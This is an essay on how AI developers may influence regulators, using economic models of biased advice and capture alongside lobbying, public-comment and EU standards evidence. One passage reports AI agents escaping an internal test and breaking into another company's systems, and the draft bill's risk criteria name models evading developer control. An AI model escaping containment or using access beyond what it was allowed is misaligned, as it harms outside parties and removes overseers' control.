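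Dessein also found cases in which the decision-maker should hand control to an intermediary. Suppose the company's bias is 0.3, so that its direct advice is worthless and letting it decide is worse than guessing. The regulator instead gives the decision to a committee with a bias of 0.15, halfway between its own and the company's. The company is now close enough to the decision-maker to report credibly "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.2, and the committee sets the limit at 0.25 or 0.75 accordingly. The regulator loses 0.043 because the company's advice is imprecise and 0.15² because the committee is biased, or 0.066 in total, compared with 0.083 if it guesses. A standards committee that leans towards industry can therefore serve the public better than an impartial one, because companies will tell it more.

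Dessein found that keeping a veto over an expert's proposals typically makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. An expert that fears rejection adjusts its proposals towards what will pass, so they reveal less of what it knows. The European Commission has something like a veto, since it checks a finished standard before citing it. But the Commission can also read the text and compare it with the law, whereas Dessein's decision-maker learns only from the proposal.

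### An agency that hides what it finds

The models so far treat the regulator as a single actor, but in practice a legislature relies on an agency, which may have its own reasons to keep quiet. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied organisations with three layers, such as a government, its defence department and a contractor. In his running example, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner. If the engineer earns a fixed wage and nobody can make side payments, the engineer has no reason to lie and the owner learns everything. Once the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both do better if the engineer under-reports faults and they share the gain. If the owner observes only delivery, the engineer's reports become worthless.

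Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier as evidence that such coalitions exist. Crozier studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and it was very hard to get them to say what went on in their shops. Tirole thought long relationships made these coalitions easier to sustain, and that this helps explain why organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts.

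*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) turned this into a theory of regulatory capture. A monopoly has either low or high underlying costs, and only the company knows which. It can also reduce its costs through effort, which Congress cannot see. In an example with invented numbers, the underlying cost is $8 or $10 a unit. Each unit of effort lowers the unit cost by $1, and effort e costs the managers e²/2 million dollars.

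Congress asks a high-cost company to bring its unit cost down to $4. That takes 6 units of effort, for which Congress must pay the managers $18 million. A low-cost company could pretend to have high costs and reach $4 with only 4 units of effort, which cost it $8 million. It would pocket the other $10 million, and any terms that Congress offers a low-cost company must be at least as good as this. Economists call the $10 million an information rent. With ψ for the cost of effort and Δβ for the $2 difference between the two types,

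Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ) = 18 − 8 = 10

The agency sometimes finds proof that the company's costs are low. It cannot forge such proof, but it can hide it and claim that the search failed, which is believable because searches sometimes fail. If the agency reports the proof, Congress withdraws the rent, so the company will pay up to $10 million to keep the proof hidden.

Favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. The company may offer a future job, or refrain from criticising the agency in public, and it runs a legal risk if it offers cash. Let each dollar of benefit to the agency cost the company 1 + λ dollars. Write s₁ for the agency's pay when it proves that costs are low, and s₀ for its pay when it reports nothing. Silence does not pay if

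(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)

If λ is 1, every dollar of favours costs the company two, and Congress must offer the agency at least $5 million for the report.

Congress can also make the secret less valuable. Suppose it asks a high-cost company for a unit cost of $6 instead of $4. The high-cost type now needs 4 units of effort and the low-cost type needs 2, so the rent falls to 8 − 2 = $6 million and a reward of $3 million is enough. But high-cost companies now run less efficiently. The threat of capture has made the rule worse even though nobody has taken a bribe, which is why Laffont and Tirole describe visible collusion as only the tip of the iceberg. The low-cost company also loses, because its rent would have stayed higher if it could not influence the agency.

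Governments do not usually reimburse AI developers for their costs, but a developer might save money if an agency withheld evidence that a safeguard was cheap. The inequality still applies, though the amounts could be far larger. If silence were worth $1 billion to the developer and only a tenth of its spending on influence benefited the agency, the agency would need a reward of $100 million for reporting the evidence (these figures are also invented). No civil service pays bonuses on that scale. A government would instead have to make favours much harder to deliver, for example by restricting officials' later employment, or reduce how much depends on one agency's report.

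### Soft capture

A company may also pay a supervisor not to investigate in the first place. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model. Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, modelled capture without any payment. They noted that outright bribery and the elaborate pay schemes meant to prevent it are both rare in Western countries, yet many rulings clearly favour the regulated companies.

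In this model, the agency can carry out its own study at a cost of m, or use a less accurate study that the company offers for free. The legislature can confirm that it received a report but cannot judge its quality, so it pays the agency m on delivery. The agency forwards the company's study and saves the cost of its own. The company gains because poor evidence lets a low-cost company keep more of its rent. The arrangement requires no promises or bribes, so a bribery investigation would not detect it.

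The company would prefer to supply no information, but it offers a free study because the agency would otherwise produce a better one. If the agency could no longer produce its own study, the company would stop offering one.

A legislature that understands all this has three choices, which invented numbers make easier to compare. Suppose the company is equally likely to have low or high costs. The agency's study would cost $1 million and be right 90% of the time, while the company's study is right 70% of the time. The legislature could abolish the agency's role and rely on its own guess, which is right half the time. It could accept the company's study but treat it as 70% reliable. Or it could pay a bonus only when the company's later behaviour shows that the report was right.

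The bonus has to make the agency's own study worth the trouble. Doing the study raises the agency's chance of a bonus B from 70% to 90%, so

(0.9 − 0.7) × B ≥ $1 million

and B must be at least $5 million. On average the legislature would pay out $4.5 million for a study that costs $1 million. If the company improved its own study to 80% accuracy, the minimum bonus would double to $10 million. The true figure is higher still, because a company that can no longer rely on the agency's thrift has a reason to offer an ordinary bribe, and the bonus must outbid that as well.

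The legislature tolerates soft capture when the company's study is fairly good and not much worse than the agency's. A company that can choose the quality of its study will make it just good enough for the legislature to tolerate the capture. Better experts at the agency force the company to produce a better study, so agency expertise is valuable even when the agency publishes no research of its own.

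Soft capture that is tolerated is weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because it leaves the public worse off than an honest and diligent agency would, but better off than having no information.

Agrell and Gautier support the model with cases from older industries. In 1974 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration relied on industry consultants who estimated that complying with a rule on vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic, would cost $1 billion. Companies spent $228–278 million. In Sweden, the electricity regulator endorsed a voluntary compensation scheme for power cuts that the industry association had written. When Parliament pressed the regulator to produce its own rules, its 2005 proposal kept the structure and amounts of the industry scheme. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because the consultants may have failed to foresee cheaper methods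 and the Swedish regulator may have thought the industry's amounts were reasonable.

California's confidential summaries of internal AI risks meet some of the same conditions, since the agency can see that a summary has arrived but cannot check what it says. An agency with its own testers might receive better summaries even if it never ran a test.

### Two experts instead of one

A natural remedy for slanted advice is to get a second opinion. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) analyzes a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting them is never better than consulting only one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps unless both are extremists, in which case their advice is of no use.

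The earlier example shows why. Add a safety group that wants the limit 0.1 stricter than the regulator does, while the company still wants it 0.1 looser. The company states whether θ is below some boundary a, and the safety group states whether θ is above some boundary c. If the two statements split the scale into three ranges, the regulator sets the middle of each. Each expert must be indifferent at its own boundary:

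a + 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (a + c)/2]

c − 0.1 = ½ × [(a + c)/2 + (c + 1)/2]

The solution is a = 0.2 and c = 0.8, and the regulator sets 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Its expected loss is (0.2³ + 0.6³ + 0.2³)/12, or 0.019, down from 0.031 with the company alone. The regulator relies on the company to admit when the limit should be very tight, and on the safety group to admit when it can be very loose. Each admission goes against the interest of the expert making it. A second company with the same bias could add nothing, because it would make the same admission at the same point.

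The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that opposed experts may reveal the whole truth if they can answer each other in an extended debate. But Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, found that full revelation is impossible if equilibria must survive small errors in what the experts observe. The more modest conclusion that a decision-maker should consult experts whose biases are small and opposite still holds.

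Ten developers who all want a looser rule are therefore a poor substitute for one developer and one informed critic. A safety group that has never seen the internal test results cannot be the critic in this example, and most groups outside the companies have not seen them.

The influence of opposed interest groups does not always cancel out. Laffont and Tirole extended their model to include environmentalists, who want the monopoly to produce less because production pollutes. When the agency proves that the company's costs are high, Congress lets the company produce more than if the agency had reported nothing. The environmentalists would therefore pay the agency to hide that proof, just as the company would pay it to hide proof of low costs, and Congress has to guard against both. If shutting the company down is not an option, the best policy leaves it a higher rent when the environmentalists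 are better organised. Consumers who want high output have no such influence, because they gain when the agency reports the truth, and the agency can be paid only to hide evidence.

In Krishna and Morgan's model, experts speak to the decision-maker, while in Laffont and Tirole's, interest groups pay someone else to keep quiet. Laffont and Tirole's companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1988), considers public hearings, where advocacy groups can challenge a rule proposed by an agency that may have sided with the industry. A critic who can speak in public, with some evidence, is more useful than one who can only pressure the agency privately.

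### A go-between who filters

Sometimes a regulator hears from a company only through an intermediary. The regulator can then be better informed if the intermediary distorts the company's messages than if it passes them on faithfully.

The company with a bias of 0.3 is too biased for direct advice to work. It will not admit that the limit should be tight, because the regulator would then set a limit far stricter than the company wants. A go-between can help by passing on every "tight" message unchanged but randomly changing 2 out of every 27 "loose" messages to "tight". A "tight" message is then weaker evidence that the limit should be tight, since it sometimes comes from a company for which a loose limit would be right. The regulator responds to "tight" with 0.25 and to "loose" with 0.55. A company with θ = 0.1 wants 0.4, halfway between these, so companies with θ below 0.1 now truthfully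 report "tight". The regulator's loss falls from 0.083 to about 0.071. Ivanov (2014) gives a general condition under which mediation helps even when direct talk conveys no information.

This go-between follows a fixed rule, but a real one has preferences. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that for any bias there is some self-interested mediator who serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral device could. In the example, a go-between who wants the limit 0.15 stricter than the regulator does would be willing to filter this way. After hearing "loose", they know that θ averages 0.55 and so would like a limit of 0.40. That is equally far from 0.25 and 0.55, so they do not mind which word they pass on.

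*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* applies this idea to a minister who hears a junior official's advice through a senior one. A senior whose bias is opposite to the junior's can make the minister better informed, and for some biases this arrangement beats delegation, contrary to Dessein's result for direct advice. With a company bias of 0.28, for instance, the kind of filter described above gives a loss of about 0.069, compared with 0.078 under delegation. The opposite bias is not strictly necessary, according to another working paper, *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction as the expert can improve information transmission*.

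These results show that a biased go-between can help, but not that the usual ones do. In the example, a slightly stricter go-between would turn every message into "tight", and the regulator would learn nothing. Even a go-between with the right bias is indifferent about altering messages, so they have no particular reason to alter exactly 2 in 27.

Kosenko (2020), in *Mediated Persuasion*, gives firmer guidance on choosing a mediator. In his model, the sender never gains from mediation, but the receiver can. The receiver does best with a mediator who wants more disclosure than the sender does but less than complete disclosure. These results assume that the mediator suits the receiver. Salamanca, in *Mediation Design by an Informed Party*, studies an expert who chooses the form of mediation after learning the facts. The regulator must then treat that choice as evidence, as it should when a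 developer with bad test results selects its own auditor.

### Where the assumptions fail

The regulator in these examples knows how biased the company is. Suppose instead that it believes the bias is 0.1 when the true value is 0.3. If it takes advice, it still sets 0.15 or 0.65, but the company now says "loose" whenever θ is above 0.1. The regulator loses 0.071, more than twice what it expected but less than if it had guessed. If it delegates, it loses 0.090. If the true bias is 0.5, the company always says "loose", and the regulator loses 0.106 with advice and 0.25 with delegation. Dessein's case for delegation is therefore weakest when the regulator is unsure what the company wants. Asking the company how biased it is may not solve this. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) examines experts who declare their own bias before the decision-maker chooses one of them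 to give advice. An expert who hopes to be chosen has a reason to understate its bias.

In these models, the company also knows the truth. Developers often do not, as METR's work inside Anthropic showed. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015), the expert must spend resources to learn anything. It tells the decision-maker everything it knows but chooses to learn less. A duty to disclose does not help much with such an expert, because it has nothing further to disclose, but a duty to run particular tests would help.

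Most rules are too complicated to represent as one number between 0 and 1, as these models do. A developer may agree with the regulator about how to test for a dangerous capability and disagree only about who should pay. Its advice on the test could then be exact. But if the more reliable test is also more expensive, the developer's interest in the cost will bias its advice on the method. The models also leave out the choice of topic. A company can keep one measure off the agenda by persuading officials to argue about another, such as training compute.

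Other decisions are yes-or-no. A regulator may only be able to approve or refuse a model's release. *Accept or reject* finds that advice to an uninformed decision-maker then gives the same outcome as delegating the decision to the adviser. Suppose models' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and release is in the public interest above 0.5, but the developer wants release above 0.4. The developer recommends every model above 0.4. These average 0.7, so the regulator does best to approve them all, including the tenth of all models that fall between 0.4 and 0.5. If the developer's cut-off drops to 0.2, the recommended models still average 0.6. The regulator still does best to approve every one, although three-tenths of all models are now approved against the public interest. Even if the regulator knows that the developer is biased, it can't do better than agree unless it has evidence of its own.

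Finally, the results depend on whether anyone can check a statement. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a company can withhold evidence but not falsify it. In these models, a company whose records prove that a loose limit is safe will show them. The regulator then assumes that the silent companies have worse records, so the best of those disclose theirs too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent. The process stops early if a company can plausibly say that it never ran the test, the same excuse that protects the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model. A standard that requires developers to register each test before they run it would remove that excuse.

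## Lobbyists and public comments as sources of evidence

Officials are short of time as well as facts, though the formal models assume they can absorb advice without effort. A congressional aide who covers AI may also cover trade and health. Lobbyists offer to do much of the work of turning what a company says into a memo, an amendment or a bill. Companies, universities and advocacy groups also send written comments when a federal agency asks for them. Most comments are public, so researchers can count and compare them. Evidence on private lobbying comes mainly from interviews, spending records and occasional leaks.

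### Lobbying as free staff time

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, proposes that lobbying works by saving legislators labour. A legislator has several goals and too few staff to pursue them all, and a lobbyist makes one of those goals easier to pursue by supplying research, political intelligence and draft text. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying worked mainly by changing minds or buying votes.

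Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours a month for AI safety and housing, and splits them equally. A step on either issue, such as drafting a clause or briefing a possible co-sponsor, takes 10 hours, so the office manages five steps on each. A lobbyist then provides material that reduces the time a step on AI takes to 5 hours. The office now takes ten steps on AI and still takes five on housing, although the senator's opinions have not changed. An office with no interest in AI would take no steps on it with or without the material, so a lobbyist gains nothing by helping it.

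Because the company and the legislator broadly want the same thing, the company does not have to overcome the disbelief that limits an adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. But a senator who wants an AI safety law, and has nobody to write one, may accept a company's draft along with its choices about details such as who picks the auditor and when the government may step in. Free labour also leads an office to work more on issues for which somebody can afford to supply it. Safety groups can provide the same help if they have skilled staff, but industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite.

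### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said in a statement that policymakers had wanted to see its June policy framework written as a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of offices already working on the subject. Mowshowitz quotes the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino's account is close to how Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying.

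CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report, sets out the main terms. Evaluators who had registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, provided that the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it. The risk would have to meet three conditions:

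- it is foreseeable and imminent;
- it threatens more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

The bill would also override some state laws.

Specialists read the text within a day, and Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and liked its provisions on auditors' access to information. But he judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer, because the draft gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and a narrower power to shut down models in an emergency. The draft also did not require auditors to hold a government licence, and he expected unlicensed auditors to compete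 by offering developers the least bothersome audit.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode went further and concluded that the draft bill would leave the public less protected than existing law. A judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but the bill did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model running. States would lose their power to suspend models. Anthropic's June framework had said that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's own proposals. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that by this standard the bill should not have overridden any state law. The framework had asked for power over models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The bill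 also required the risk to be imminent.

David Sacks objected that the draft's lower threshold for a frontier model could reach much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). His objection is hard to reconcile with the June framework that the bill was meant to put into law. That framework covered only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

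Cimino replied two days after the leak. He defended the requirement for a court order as a guard against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state law and was looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. He pointed out that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came directly from California law, but said it was probably time to reconsider them.

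The thresholds show how supplied text can contain a choice that is easy to miss. California's SB 53 uses these numbers to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model. A threshold that sensibly determines what goes into a safety report may be far too high for an emergency power, but a busy aide who recognised it from an existing law would have little reason to question it.

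Mowshowitz also argued that the thresholds would have missed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. He is only partly right, because according to Cimino the draft required developers to report any model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, whatever the damage. His objection applies better to the power to halt a model, but even there a court would consider the harm the model might do next, which could be much greater than the harm already done.

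Anthropic had a stake in the shutdown clause, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Critics thought the company was protecting its business. Bullock noted that someone who took safety seriously might also want to limit these powers if they did not trust the president to use them fairly. The text fits both motives, so it doesn't show which one the company had. Congress has not passed the bill, so the episode is not regulatory capture.

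Draft text is easier to check than a private briefing about a model's capabilities, because any competent lawyer can compare it with existing law without access to the company. But until Politico published the bill, only the readers Anthropic had chosen could do this.

### Who gets a meeting

Lobbyists also sell access to politicians. Alexander Hirsch and colleagues modelled this in *Lobbyists as Gatekeepers* (2023). In their model, a politician cannot tell in advance which companies are worth meeting, and a lobbyist who brings only good clients earns the politician's trust.

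Suppose a useful meeting saves an office an hour of work and a useless one wastes an hour. If only 30% of the companies that ask for a meeting have something useful to say, the office is better off refusing them all. But it will agree to meet a lobbyist's clients if the lobbyist screens them so that 80% have something useful to say. Companies with weak cases will then pay the lobbyist for an introduction too. The lobbyist can earn more by accepting some of them, until only half the meetings are useful and the office gains nothing overall.

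Hirsch and colleagues found that lobbyists who care only about profit are less selective about which clients they introduce to a politician than lobbyists who also care about policy. The more selective lobbyists can end up earning more because the politician trusts their introductions. The researchers tested this idea on reports that lobbyists for foreign clients must file in the United States, and found that lobbyists were more selective when they were ideologically closer to the politician.

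This vouching is less useful on frontier AI than it sounds, because a lobbyist can judge whether a client is serious but cannot check a developer's account of its unreleased models. The largest developers also have little need for introductions. One person told Wei and colleagues that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub, and large developers have hired former congressional staff who helped write important AI policies. Gatekeepers probably matter more to small companies and new advocacy groups, which may lack both contacts and the money to hire someone who has them.

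### Too much information

When an American agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a proposal, invites comments from anyone and considers them before issuing the final version. If it ignores a serious objection, a court may strike the rule down. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that this well-meant procedure is flawed because it does not limit how much material a participant may send. The sender does the work of writing a technical report, but the agency has to do the work of reading it, and so does any outside group that wants to answer it.

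Suppose companies submit 40 reports and each takes 15 hours to assess. An advocacy group with one analyst would need 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, which is longer than most comment periods. The group will probably give up on much of the material. The agency has to continue, and it has good reason to concentrate on the objections most likely to end up in court, which tend to come from participants with lawyers. Companies can gain control this way even if every report is accurate, because the control comes from the volume and complexity of the material. A law against false statements would therefore not help, and a duty to disclose more could make the problem worse.

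Wei and colleagues call this mechanism information overload. Their definition also covers campaigns that send an agency many similar letters to create the appearance of support. Information overload is the opposite of withholding, but a company can do both, for example by sending long reports on its public products while saying little about its internal models.

### What the comments on AI contain

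If companies used comments in this way, their submissions on AI should contain an unusual amount of technical evidence. Tran and colleagues tested this with 2,664 comments on proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They counted 40 dockets, the public files that agencies keep on each proposal or request, though one of their regression tables lists only 26. They extracted the citations with a language model and checked the results against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They then sorted about 26,500 citations into websites, research articles, government documents and legal sources. More than half were websites.

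Long comments naturally cite more, so the researchers used a regression that compares commenters at equal length. Its main result amounts to this formula:

expected citations = 4.01 × r × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

Here r is the ratio for each type of commenter, with business set at 1. A comment twice as long as another has about 2.4 times as many citations. The ratios and the citation counts they imply for a comment of typical length are as follows.

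| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Expected citations at typical length | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 9.6 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Business | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The top four groups showed no statistically significant differences in total citations, but all four cited significantly more than businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations. Counting only companies' own comments therefore understates how much evidence industry supplies.

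These results weaken the claim that companies capture AI regulators through comments alone. An agency that reads its docket receives plenty of evidence from people outside the industry, including most of the research. The regression removes differences in length, although sheer length is part of Wagner's complaint. The raw totals partly address this limitation, since universities and civil society groups together cited 2,448 research articles, against 1,191 for businesses and trade associations.

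Other forms of overload would not show up in these data, because the researchers removed mass-comment campaigns, comments shorter than two pages and supplementary attachments such as appended reports. They excluded mass campaigns because earlier work had found that these have little measurable effect on final rules, and attachments because only 165 submissions had more than one. But a long technical appendix is exactly the kind of material Wagner had in mind.

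A citation count is also a poor measure of what a company knows. A developer might tell an agency that a safeguard doubles the cost of running a model, and cite nothing because the figure comes from its own accounts. An advocacy group that disputes the figure might cite ten published papers, none of them based on the developer's data. The group would have the higher citation count, but the developer would still have the information the agency needs.

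### Evidence that commenters made themselves

Tran and colleagues also looked at how often commenters cite their own organisation's work. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, and businesses did not stand out. The researchers had expected AI businesses to cite themselves more than others, because a study of submissions on public health had found that food companies did. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

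Of businesses' 117 citations to their own research, 75 (64%) were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 49% for civil society groups and 38% for universities. Tran and colleagues suggest that the high share for businesses may point to an attempt at information capture. They also write that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their figures do not support this. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. Even self-cited preprints made up a larger share of universities' research citations (16%) than of businesses' (10%).

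Preprints are normal in this field. They made up 42% of all citations to research, with no significant difference between types of commenter, and more than two-fifths of the preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. A developer that has run the only tests of its own model has to cite itself or give no source. The problem for the agency is that nobody else can repeat those tests, even if the paper is peer reviewed.

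### Whether agencies change their rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared commenters' requests with the changes agencies made to more than 30 federal rules between proposal and final version. Agencies tended to move the rules towards what business commenters wanted, but showed no such tendency for other groups.

That looks like capture, but companies may simply have sent more useful comments, with workable changes and data on costs. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. We can't tell which explanation is right just from measuring who got their way.

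Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the comments an agency cites have influenced its rule. Love studied agencies' citations of public comments in 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of cases, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments in order to reject them, especially comments from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. An AI company that an agency cites often in its explanation of a rule may therefore have had very little influence on the rule.

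The two studies are compatible, because an agency can reject most of what it cites and still lean towards business when it makes changes. The older study covered rules from the 1990s and early 2000s, and neither study was about AI. Many of the AI dockets that Tran and colleagues studied have not yet led to a regulation, so nobody can say whether agencies sided with the better-documented comments.

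### Influence outside the comment file

A study of public comments cannot show what a company tells officials in person, because comments contain only what the company is willing to put in writing for its rivals and critics to read. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anthropic's draft bill went to congressional offices, so it would not have appeared in an agency's docket.

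Wei and colleagues tried to learn about these private channels through 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research organisations and civil society. They invited no one then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each person a list of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management, in which a company selects what to tell officials and what to withhold, in 9.

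Interviews suit this subject because the people involved can describe dinners, briefings and phone calls that leave no public record. The counts measure how many experts thought a mechanism important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The list may also have prompted some answers. Although the interviewees worried about industry influence, most did not believe American AI policy was already captured.

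One interviewee called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. Trade associations can make a policy look like the view of a whole industry, although large companies may have more control over an association's decisions. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser with the same bias adds nothing, which implies that officials are wrong to treat agreement among similarly biased developers as confirmation.

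News reports cover more cases in less detail. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and playing down risks, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their design could not have measured it. Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers had shared stories about industry influence. The other 75 were Reuters stories, mostly from the months around international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, so the results depended largely on which articles were chosen.

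The labels required considerable judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The list also counts breaking or misreading existing privacy, copyright and competition law, which can be serious misconduct without changing any policy. Any of the 249 instances is capture under Wei and colleagues' test only if it also led to an outcome against the public interest. The list is most useful as a set of things for investigators to look for.

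Congressional hearings are public, but they feature a far narrower range of speakers than comment files because committees choose who testifies, while anyone can submit a comment. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 people who testified overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

### What the spending records show

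American companies must also report what they spend on federal lobbying. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, while Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

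The growth began earlier in the year. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year before, and that OpenAI spent $2.22 million, almost double. Both still spend less than the older technology companies. Google regularly reports more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

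Lobbying filings are more reliable for tracking one company's spending over time than for ranking companies against each other. The three filings for the third quarter add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting, with Nvidia using a definition from the tax code while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law.

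Spending is also weak evidence of what a company wants. Anthropic spent some of its money promoting a bill that would require testing and outside evaluation, though critics thought the bill weak. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was more careful, saying in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry. Some of the money is unrelated to safety rules. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic has spent at least $90,000 in California on policies that favour building data centres.

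The filings list the subjects each company lobbied on. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed export controls, children's online safety and electricity costs for data centres, while OpenAI listed cybersecurity assessments of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. But companies do not have to attach the memos and draft clauses their lobbyists hand over, so a reader can see that OpenAI discussed how the government should assess its models without learning what it proposed.

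## Who writes Europe's AI standards

In the EU, a company's employees can join the committee that writes the detailed rules for high-risk AI systems, whereas in Washington the company has to persuade a legislator or an official to adopt its wording. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up the EU committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. Its standards do not cover frontier models, but some companies that build such models, including Google, have employees on it.

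### The first draft

The process starts with a request from the Commission, in which officials decide what the standards have to cover. The first request, in May 2023, came before the AI Act was final, so the Commission replaced it in 2025 with one that matches the Act.

Five working groups write the drafts. An expert usually gets in by joining a national standards body, often for a fee, and asking it for a place. In the working group, experts speak for themselves and their employers, not for their country. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, cites Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting. Shrishak said that a group often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies send in their internal policies, which then frame the discussion.

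Suppose a hiring software company's policy is to test for bias by comparing how often its software recommends men and women. If the first draft of a standard contains this test, a trade union that also cares about age and disability has to persuade the drafting group to add tests for them. The company already complies with the draft, so every addition costs it money. Its policy may still be the best text available, because the company has used it on real products.

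Many drafts build on existing international texts. CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give priority to work by their global counterparts, ISO and IEC, where it meets European needs. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards in preparation at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the international texts, and six of those editors represented companies. The societal groups on JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the ISO/IEC meetings, so they may first see a text after others have settled its basic concepts.

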